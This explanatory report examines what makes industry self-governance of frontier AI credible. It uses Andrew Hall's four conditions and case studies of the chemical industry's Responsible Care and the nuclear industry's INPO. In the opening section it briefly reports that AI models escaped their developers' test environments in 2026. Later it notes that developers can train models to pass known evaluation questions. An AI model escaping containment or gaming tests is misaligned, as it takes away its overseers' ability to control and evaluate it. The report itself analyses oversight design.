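# Credible self-governance bodies for frontier AI: independence, the cost of staying out, broad membership and regulatory backstops

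## What makes an industry-run oversight body believable

A self-governance body is an organisation that an industry sets up or funds to write rules for its members or judge their conduct. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, stockbrokers and advertisers have all founded such bodies, often after a disaster or under the threat of a law. In 2026, several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began planning one. The obvious suspicion is that a body funded by the companies it judges will decide in their favour.

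In April 2026, the political economist Andrew Hall argued in "Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?", published in his newsletter *Free Systems*, that self-governance is more credible when it combines at least four things: independent assessment by people with real expertise, incentives that make staying out costly, membership broad enough to prevent free-riding, and a backstop of regulators, insurers or courts. The Hoover Institution lists Hall as a senior fellow and as a professor at Stanford's business school. He has advised technology companies for eight years and played a small part in designing the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions.

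The American frontier developers in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and the leading Chinese ones include Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Their rankings vary by week and by measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index in November, while IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the Arena leaderboard, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, 22nd. Arena counts users' votes in blind comparisons, so it measures preference more than ability. Oversight of these companies became pressing during 2026 because existing arrangements failed one after another. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause dangerous development in February. Models then escaped their developers' test environments,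 which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited as evidence of real risks that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate. The US government improvised. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5, the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and both restrictions ended in informal negotiation. By 15 September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

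### Why a developer's promise is weak evidence

Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause development shows the difficulty, partly because there is little reason to think the company made it in bad faith. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the protections each required. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the old commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the new approach as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In a passage of the policy quoted by PC Gamer's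 *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

That reasoning may be correct, but it is also why outsiders could not safely rely on the pledge. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a pause is needed, which is when a competitor's lead makes breaking it most attractive. Sincere and cynical developers can publish identical words beforehand, so the words do not help anyone tell them apart. Economists call this cheap talk. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, writes that OpenAI responded to the same competitive pressure as Anthropic by cutting the time it spent on safety testing before release.

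The alternative is for a company to bind itself. Hall contrasts asking the public to trust that a company won't do harm with being able to show that it can't. He had set out the theory in January, in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), using an example from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast. Before 1688 the English Crown often changed the terms of its loans after borrowing, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After the revolution of 1688–89 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change taxes or loan terms. Parliament agreed to fund the state, and a king who broke the bargain faced a credible threat of removal. Each side now did better by keeping the bargain than by breaking it, which made the arrangement "self-enforcing" in North and Weingast's terms. A commitment is credible in this sense if whoever made it would lose by breaking it, whatever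 their character.

Hall then applied the idea to the "constitution" that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it, so Hall compared it to the reforms of Frederick the Great, which depended on one enlightened ruler and did not bind his successors. The history of Anthropic's scaling policy fits this comparison uncomfortably well. The changelog and title page of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) show at least six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the February changes and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments an error, was not at the company when it made those commitments.

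In Hall's view, an enforcer need not be a government. It could be a trust or an insurer with audit rights, provided that the company cannot fire it or rewrite its contract alone. As a modest start, he proposed an external board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to safety evaluations and the power to delay a release by 90 days. To address the worry about competitors, he suggested that a developer could commit to outside review on the condition that its main rivals accept the same. The English example does not fully carry over to AI, though, because the Crown needed lenders who could refuse it, and it is much less clear who can refuse a frontier developer something it badly needs.

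### Five kinds of body

Oversight bodies differ most in what they can do to a company that defies them. Thomas illustrates this with a hypothetical developer whose new model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer releases the model without completing the further safety tests that the rules require, and the consequences depend on the kind of body.

| Kind of body | Its ordinary work | What it can do about the release |
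|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Represents members, shares information, drafts common practices | Object, or at most expel the member |
| Standards body | Writes the test and the pass mark | Very little alone; buyers, insurers or a law must require compliance |
| Third-party assessor | Tests the model or audits the developer | Report the failure, if its contract lets it publish |
| Oversight board | Rules on particular decisions under a charter | Order a reversal, if the company has bound itself to obey |
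| Self-regulatory organisation | Writes binding rules, inspects members, punishes breaches | Suspend the model, fine the developer or bar it from operating |

The standard American example of a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas calls the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association, a "proto-SRO". He writes that it lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. These are nearly all the features in the bottom row of the table.

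A body's name is a poor guide to its powers. Press reports described the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning as both a standards body and a self-regulatory one modelled on FINRA. But the three companies intended to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That would make it a different kind of institution from FINRA, which the SEC oversees.

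An assessor's power also depends on what the developer lets it see. Evaluators who test a proprietary model usually send their questions through the developer's own interface, which lets the developer see the questions. In August 2026 AVERI, an outside evaluator, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not read. Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the pilot's technical report, which explains how restrictions on code and checks built into the hardware kept each side's secrets from the other. The pilot still depended partly on trusting Google, and it could not verify some things. It was a real improvement on reading a company's own test results, but it fell short of an inspection in which the company plays no part.

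### Four conditions and how to test them

Hall states his conditions in general terms. Each becomes more useful as a question that a reader can put to any proposed body.

An oversight body's independence depends on who pays its assessors and who appoints them. Industry funding does not by itself rule out independence. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, proposed an American standards body funded by the leading developers, with independent technical experts and people from the open-source community on its board. There is a decent case for such funding. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that private developers recruit on market terms and that member fees can pay for evaluators and testing without waiting for annual appropriations. The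 danger is that funders can withdraw their money after an unwelcome finding. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, therefore ask for irrevocable funding, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons for every decision. Both men sit on Meta's Oversight Board and are recommending something close to its design, but the list is sensible. They find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board, hard to assess by this standard because the governing agreement is not public, trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override them.

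The cost of staying out is easier to check, because people should be able to name what an outsider loses, such as a customer, an insurance policy, a distribution channel or a legal protection. If nobody can name such a loss, the body depends on goodwill. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the creation of Meta's board from inside the company, has heard from several other platforms, including TikTok, why they considered similar boards but never built them. She says in Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, that they did not have to because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was.

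A long membership list can hide the absence of an important developer. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for outside organisations to test its Mythos model before public release, recruited more than 50 participants, but OpenAI was not among them. The Frontier Model Forum had every major developer except xAI in April 2026, by Thomas's count. Even one absentee matters if it can win customers by skipping precautions that members pay for, which is the free-rider problem. This problem is harder to solve across national borders. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies at a December meeting of signatories to the White House's AI accord as SpaceX (the entry for Musk's AI business), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, with no Chinese developer among them. Alibaba launched its Qwen4-Max in November at less than a fifth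 of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, going by the figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so customers who don't want to pay for American precautions have an alternative, at least for some work.

Lastly, a believable body can name the authority that would act if a developer ignored a finding, and the power it would use. Hall's preferred route needs no new statute, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue deception, and a company that publicly joins a code and then violates it may have deceived the public. A supervised body modelled on FINRA faces a higher legal hurdle. As Fortune notes, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, and it regulates securities rather than AI.

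The Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are a quick test case for the four questions. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. One principle holds that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles may influence opinion, but they do not bind anyone. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) mentions no assessor and no penalty for companies that stay away, and its list of attending companies does not include Meta or xAI. It also reports that the drafters did not design the principles to shape a future regulatory system.

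### Speed and remit

Hall also demands that reviews be fast and predictable, with standard tests that developers can design against in advance and specific fixes for problems instead of indefinite holds. Otherwise, he fears, the body will become a licensing regime that severely delays releases, or a cartel whose incumbents withhold approval from competitors. The workload would be heavy. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together released 44 models in 2026 up to 18 November, about one a week, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a survey by the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Predictable tests can also be less rigorous, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. Publishing the method and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret, as AVERI's pilot did with its prompts, looks like the most workable compromise.

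The other demand is that the body's remit extend beyond cybersecurity, the focus of Project Glasswing. Hall thinks the public's deeper complaint is about power, because a few companies are making decisions that reshape economies, labour markets and the supply of information without giving outsiders a meaningful say. Thomas proposes a much narrower remit, which would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous AI behaviour, and would leave job losses and copyright to others. Thomas's approach seems better for a body's early years. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but there is no agreed test for whether a release gives its maker too much power, and a body that ruled on such questions would struggle to be quick or predictable. Hall is still partly right, since a body that deals only with software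 flaws should not expect to calm a public that is angry about how much power these companies have.

### How far to trust the pattern

Hall warns that it is "easy to over-extrapolate" from his cases. His main examples are the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the securities industry's self-regulators and Underwriters Laboratories, a private safety certifier. The warning matters because all three became examples by lasting and becoming well known, and listing what survivors share cannot show that those features made them work. Success can also be partial. Nuclear safety improved markedly after utilities founded INPO, but American nuclear power stagnated for decades.

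A body that met all four conditions and still failed would count against them. The securities industry comes close. It has compulsory membership and a federal agency behind its self-regulators, yet Thomas lists the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal and Bernie Madoff's fraud among their failures. So the conditions at least do not guarantee success. A body that lacked one or more conditions and still got its members to act against their own interests would be stronger counterevidence, because it would suggest that the missing conditions were unnecessary. Meta's board provides some evidence of this. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company and its broader recommendations do not, but Kenji Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that the recommendations have had the larger effect. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted roughly 75 percent of them in whole or in part. This evidence is ambiguous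 because the same people issue both, and Meta may follow the advice because it must obey the rulings. Hall would find it much harder to explain a purely advisory body with a similar record.

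## Responsible Care in the chemical industry: the free-rider problem

For more than a decade, the American chemical industry ran something close to a purely advisory body. Its main trade association made every member adopt the codes of Responsible Care, a programme on safety and pollution. But the association did not require outside audits of whether members followed the codes, and it did not expel anyone for ignoring them. Researchers can measure the programme's results better than those of most such schemes because chemical plants in the United States have to report their toxic emissions to the government.

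Responsible Care was a response to the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, who studied the Canadian version, date the programme to the mid-1980s and write that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some form of it by 2000. Members of the American association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), ratified it in October 1989. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain the motive with the industry's own polls, in which favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little alone to protect its reputation.

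Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency response, pollution, process safety and the handling of products after sale. The codes specified activities but not the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

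Enforcement was equally relaxed. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, partly because antitrust law often prevents competitors from punishing one another for breaking a collective agreement. A member of the association's board of chemical executives described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The nuclear industry's INPO, by contrast, could report its findings on a member to a government regulator.

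There was a reasonable case for relying on informal pressure to get members to follow the codes. Chief executives dislike embarrassment in front of their peers, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the chief executives of leading firms used quarterly regional meetings to press laggards to comply. Members could also learn from each other how to cut waste more cheaply, and their managers might come to share the values written into the codes. Whether such pressures are enough depends on how much a company gains by resisting them.

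### Why a firm that wants the rules may still stay out

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the temptation to free-ride. Six identical firms are deciding whether to join a safety programme. Joining costs a firm 10, and each firm that joins improves the industry's reputation by an amount worth 3 to each of the six, including those that stay out. With m members, a member therefore ends up with 3m − 10 and an outsider with 3m.

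If all six join, each receives 18, pays 10 and nets 8. If one stays out while the other five join, it receives 15 and pays nothing. However many others join, a firm's own membership brings it 3 and costs it 10, leaving it 7 worse off. Because of this free-rider problem, all six stay out and get nothing, although each would prefer the 8.

Now suppose that outsiders suffer a fixed loss, perhaps because insurers charge them more. At a loss of 7, a firm is indifferent between joining and staying out, and at anything above 7 it does better by joining, whatever the others do. A members-only benefit, which economists call a club good, has the same effect as a loss of equal size, since a firm cares only about the difference between being in and being out. Trade associations have trouble producing enough club goods. As Jennifer Nash notes in a chapter published by the National Academies, companies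 can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it.

The loss can also grow with the number of members, as it would if members refused to trade with outsiders. The last column of the table assumes that an outsider loses 2 for each member.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets, with no loss | Each outsider gets, losing 2 per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 | 1 |
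| 2 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | – | – |

A firm that leaves gets the outsider's payoff one row up, and a firm that joins gets the member's payoff one row down. With three members, each gets −1 and could get 2 by leaving, so the coalition dissolves. With five, each gets 5 and would get only 4 by leaving, so they stay, and the sixth firm raises its payoff from 5 to 8 by joining. With four, a member gains by leaving (from 2 to 3) and an outsider gains by joining (from 4 to 5), so whether the coalition dissolves or grows depends on who moves first.

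Economists who study treaties use two tests of stability, set out in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). A coalition is internally stable if no member can do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider can do better by joining. Here only two outcomes pass both tests: no members at all and all six. A body that relies on its members to put outsiders at a disadvantage therefore has to start large. If it opens with three founders, it may collapse, even though it would survive under the same rules with five.

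The example so far assumes that every firm that joins spends the 10, but under Responsible Care nobody checked. In the version with a fixed loss of 7, if five firms have joined honestly, the sixth gets 8 whether it joins honestly or stays out. If it signs the codes but does nothing, it avoids the loss and gets 15, as a free-rider would without the penalty. Economists call this moral hazard. Penalizing outsiders without auditing members encourages free-riders to join without changing what they do, so Hall's second condition, a cost for staying out, does little good without his first, independent assessment.

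### How large a voluntary agreement can grow

The economist Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) works out the general version of this problem for countries. The countries in his model are identical, no authority can compel them to join, and nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits. A country that cooperates gets −c + dz and one that does not gets bz, where z is the number cooperating. Setting b and d to 3 and c to 10 gives the payoffs in the six-firm example when outsiders suffer no loss.

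The table assumes that members continue with the programme whatever anyone else does, but Barrett assumes that they decide together and can respond to a departure by abandoning the programme themselves. They will carry out this threat only if doing so leaves them no worse off as a group, since otherwise they would meet again and agree not to.

With the example's numbers, an agreement among all six firms would not last. If one firm leaves, the other five could threaten to stop, but the firm that left knows they won't, because they would each get 5 by carrying on and nothing by stopping. It therefore keeps its 15. An agreement among four firms would last. If one of them leaves, the remaining three would stop, because they would each get −1 by carrying on, and the firm that left would fall from 2 to nothing. The likely result is four members, who get 2 each, and two free-riders, who get 12 each.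 This is also a difficulty for Hall's idea that an AI developer could accept outside review on condition that its main rivals do. If one rival refuses, the others may still prefer to go ahead, and the rival can rely on that.

When the benefits to members and outsiders are equal, as here, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is c/d + 1, rounded down, so the group shrinks as the benefit from each member's effort grows. If each firm's membership were worth only 1.8 to every firm instead of 3, five firms carrying on alone would each lose 1. Their threat to stop if the sixth left would then be credible, and all six could stay together, but each would net only 0.8 from full cooperation instead of 8. Barrett finds the same inverse relationship in general. Depending on the problem, full cooperation can fail with just three countries or hold among 200, but agreements among so many are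 possible only when the total gains are small.

Other versions of the model predict smaller coalitions. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) cites the well-known result that, for identical countries in the linear-quadratic case, where the cost of each further cut in pollution rises steadily, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. When countries differ in size, a country joins only if the combined population of the other members is no more than twice its own, so small countries are the most likely to free-ride. A chapter from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies Barrett's models to biodiversity and similarly concludes that treaties with many signatories are unlikely to require members to do much more than they would have done anyway.

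Barrett warned against carelessly applying the theory to firms. Where the law allows companies to cooperate, they can write a contract and ask a court to enforce it, which sovereign states mostly can't. That helps with members who break their promises, but no court will make a company sign. His example of a remedy is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which backs its limits with trade sanctions between parties and non-parties. Almost every country has joined it. He notes that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such mechanism.

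He also argued that an agreement strong enough to stop countries leaving is strong enough to make them comply, because the worst a member can do is behave as if it had left. This works only if members can see what the others do, and members of Responsible Care graded themselves.

### Poor performers and the worst accident

Unverified membership creates a second problem, which economists call adverse selection. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a good reputation they have not earned. King and Lenox describe membership as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could point to Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. The codes also made companies look more alike, so outsiders found it harder to identify the bad ones.

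King and Lenox's data fit this account up to a point. In 1990 the firms in the programme tended to be larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals than the rest of the industry, so they had more reputation to lose. (King and Lenox measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.) They also polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business, after adjusting for size. But a company with a poor record may join to get help improving it rather than to protect its reputation, and the data cannot separate the two motives. The programme was also compulsory for members of an association founded in 1872, so many of the 1990 participants had presumably joined the association for unrelated reasons. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies joined in large numbers afterwards, or that clean ones left to avoid being linked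 with them.

Accidents raise a different problem because the worst performer can do more harm than the average one. In the six-firm example, every member adds the same amount to the industry's reputation, whereas one company's failure at Bhopal damaged the whole industry. Suppose five firms have joined, outsiders face no penalty, and the sixth firm has a one-in-eight chance each year of an accident that costs every firm 40. Each firm's expected loss is 5, which cancels the five members' entire gain. The outsider still expects 15 − 5 = 10, more than the 8 it would get by joining and removing the risk.

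This weakest-link harm makes broad membership much more valuable to existing members. The five members would each gain 8 if the sixth firm joined, or 40 in total, while that firm needs only a little more than 2 to persuade it to join. The members would therefore gain by giving it money or technical help. King and Lenox suggest that large companies such as Du Pont may have seen Responsible Care in roughly this way, as a means of passing technology to weaker firms whose accidents would hurt everyone.

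Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the damage one American chemical firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up its self-regulatory institution. This is good evidence that members benefited, but weaker evidence that the public did, because the damage would shrink whether plants had become safer or outsiders had merely become less alarmed. King and Lenox had already argued that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing perceptions without reducing pollution.

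### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested this with emissions reports for 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each line of business and year, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

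Members' scores improved more slowly than those of comparable non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year, about a tenth of the standard deviation in firms' annual improvement. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself at other times, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little statistical power. King and Lenox were fairly cautious about claiming that the programme made members worse, and more confident that it had not made them better.

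Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and the rate of improvement rose after 1990. Nearly all of that acceleration came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more carefully than other firms did. Members would then have looked dirtier at the start than they really were, and their slower progress might only mean that they had fewer easy improvements left.

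Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger thought the comparison had a deeper flaw. Firms choose whether to join, and the reasons for their choice may also affect how fast they cut pollution. In their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, they also criticized the output data, because a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter the change on the official form as 0.8, 8 or 80.

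The researchers used a factor that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant under study, which economists call an instrumental variable. For companies with several plants, this factor was the characteristics of the other plants. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, but nothing has changed at its plant in Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana, which seems plausible, although the researchers ran statistical checks for problems of this kind.

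The published results were less favourable to the programme than King and Lenox's. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used a sample of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase would offset roughly four years of progress. The earlier working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no reduction on average, and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in the intensity of air pollution only under some specifications. The size of the harm clearly depends on the sample and method, but neither research team found any average benefit.

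### Why accidents may be different

The same two researchers reached a nearly opposite conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent.

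This figure needs a good deal of care. In the raw data, member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The benefit appears only when Finger and Gamper-Rabindran compare the members' rate with their estimate of what it would have been without the programme, 4.31 per 100, which is nearly four times the actual rate among non-members. The programme may well have attracted unusually risky plants, but this large adjustment rests on one instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that came under a particular air-pollution rule. The estimated benefit was also statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. When they instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even this smaller effect would be worthwhile, since they put the savings at $180 million a year.

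Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to private incentives to explain why the programme may have reduced accidents but failed on pollution, when the same companies had promised both. A company that avoids an accident also avoids lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Greater attention from senior managers can do a lot to improve safety at modest cost, especially since workers have their own reasons to want a safe plant. Cutting toxic emissions usually requires new equipment, and because regulators did not limit several of the chemicals, a company that cut them might get no return on that spending.

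In the six-firm example's terms, a company gained much more than 3 from its own safer operation, which cost it much less than 10. Peer pressure and an annual signature may be enough to close a small gap between cost and private benefit, but they had little chance of closing a large one. Responsible Care is therefore some evidence that advisory bodies can work, but only for precautions that companies already have good private reasons to take.

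### What outside auditors changed

By the time these later studies appeared, the industry had changed the programme. In 1996 it had added a voluntary peer review of management systems, which did not audit emissions. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, the industry replied, in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, report that government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, and that belonging no longer did much to distinguish companies.

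Compulsory certification began in 2005. Accredited outside auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants. Every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. On paper, this fixed the original scheme's most obvious defect. It also let researchers estimate the effect of certification on emissions by comparing members with non-members, which faced no such requirement.

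The audits made no measurable difference. The published version of *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Where government rules already covered most of the programme's activities, auditors also had less room to make members behave differently from non-members.

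The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified only that a company had a management system for setting environmental goals and checking its progress. The programme still set no targets for cutting emissions, so a company with modest goals and orderly paperwork could pass. An AI developer could pass a similar audit of its safety procedures without anyone testing its models.

Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that such audits may have some value. Audits for ISO 14001, the international environmental standard on which the chemical industry modelled its certification, also examine management systems. In the two studies of ISO 14001 that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, certified facilities cut pollution more than others did. However, those facilities had chosen to seek certification, whereas the chemical association required it of all its members, including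 any that had joined to deflect scrutiny.

King was later more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". That is hard to reconcile with the later measurements of emissions and accidents, in which the reformed programme looks much like the old one. He also says that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and tend to use third parties to check compliance. This is consistent with Responsible Care's history.

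## Nuclear power's INPO: peer review, insurance and a regulator behind it

The auditors who certified chemical companies mostly checked management systems, but INPO's evaluators watch crews run a nuclear plant, including in simulated emergencies, and then tell the utility's chief executive what they found. American utilities agreed to this after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes a crisis of confidence that threatened the industry's existence. Every nuclear utility joined because an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public and politicians against all the others, much as Bhopal damaged every chemical company, and because a utility cannot use a reactor for anything else.

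Government pressure also contributed to INPO's creation. INPO acknowledges that the president's commission of inquiry into the accident influenced the decision to create it, in its chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. INPO now has 22 members, and every company with a licence to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant has belonged to it continuously.

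On paper, INPO is not very independent. Members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million, their chief executives fill nearly all the seats on its board, and about a third of its technical staff are on loan. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry cannot overrule the board. But unlike a company that pays for its own audit, a utility that pays for INPO also wants strict evaluations of other members' plants, even if it might like a lenient one of its own, and no member pays enough to get its way alone.

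### How an evaluation works

INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. Large reviews by 18 to 25 experts, under the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, alternate with smaller visits whose size depends on the plant's recent performance. Before arriving, INPO studies the plant's data and often observes the plant at a busy time, such as a refuelling shutdown. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other plants. They are harder to fool than generalist auditors, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants. INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 such peers in 2025.

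On site, the team compares what it sees with written standards that often exceed federal requirements. It reviews operations, maintenance, fire protection and several other areas, and tests control-room crews in a simulator. At a closing meeting, the team presents its results to the utility's chief executive. It often adds impressions it cannot yet prove, so that managers can deal with a problem before it affects performance. The utility receives a confidential report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5.

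Weak plants get more visits and help. If managers do not respond, INPO's chief executive approaches the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Other utilities also apply pressure. INPO writes that its evaluations lead to "peer-to-peer accountability", and it brings members' chief executives together at an annual conference. In its account for the NRC, INPO does not say whether they see one another's ratings there, and it lists plant-specific evaluation details among the things members should not share.

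Ratings can also cost a utility money. Members insured by Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, have told INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports. INPO says the results affect what members pay for insurance, but not by how much.

### Peach Bottom

One of INPO's failures became public in unusual detail. In January 1988 the Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written about the company's Peach Bottom plant. The submission, Austin (1988), includes Pate's chronology of several years of warnings.

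In December 1984 INPO found clear evidence of declining performance at Peach Bottom. It told the company's two top executives that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. INPO moved up the plant's next evaluation and then gave it a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards were "unacceptably low", and wrote again when managers reacted defensively. In April 1986 he met Everett privately to discuss an error in moving the reactor's control rods. Similar errors had occurred at other plants, but Peach Bottom's operators had not been trained on them.

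The company drew up two improvement programmes, and after an evaluation in October 1986 INPO raised the rating to 4. The higher rating was misleading. Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers complained to management about the operators' behaviour and, when that failed, told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. Workers later told company investigators that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at once, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

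INPO had therefore recognised the weak management 27 months before the shutdown, but it had not discovered the sleeping and could not make the company fix the problems it did find. The insurance link did not help much either. Since November 1984 INPO had been instructed to send NEIL every evaluation report as a condition of the company's cover, but Pate's chronology mentions no action by the insurer.

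The NRC's milder measures had failed as well. In 1986 it criticised the same defensive management and imposed a $200,000 penalty, and its chairman met Everett privately. The shutdown order was different because the company could not restart the plant without the agency's approval.

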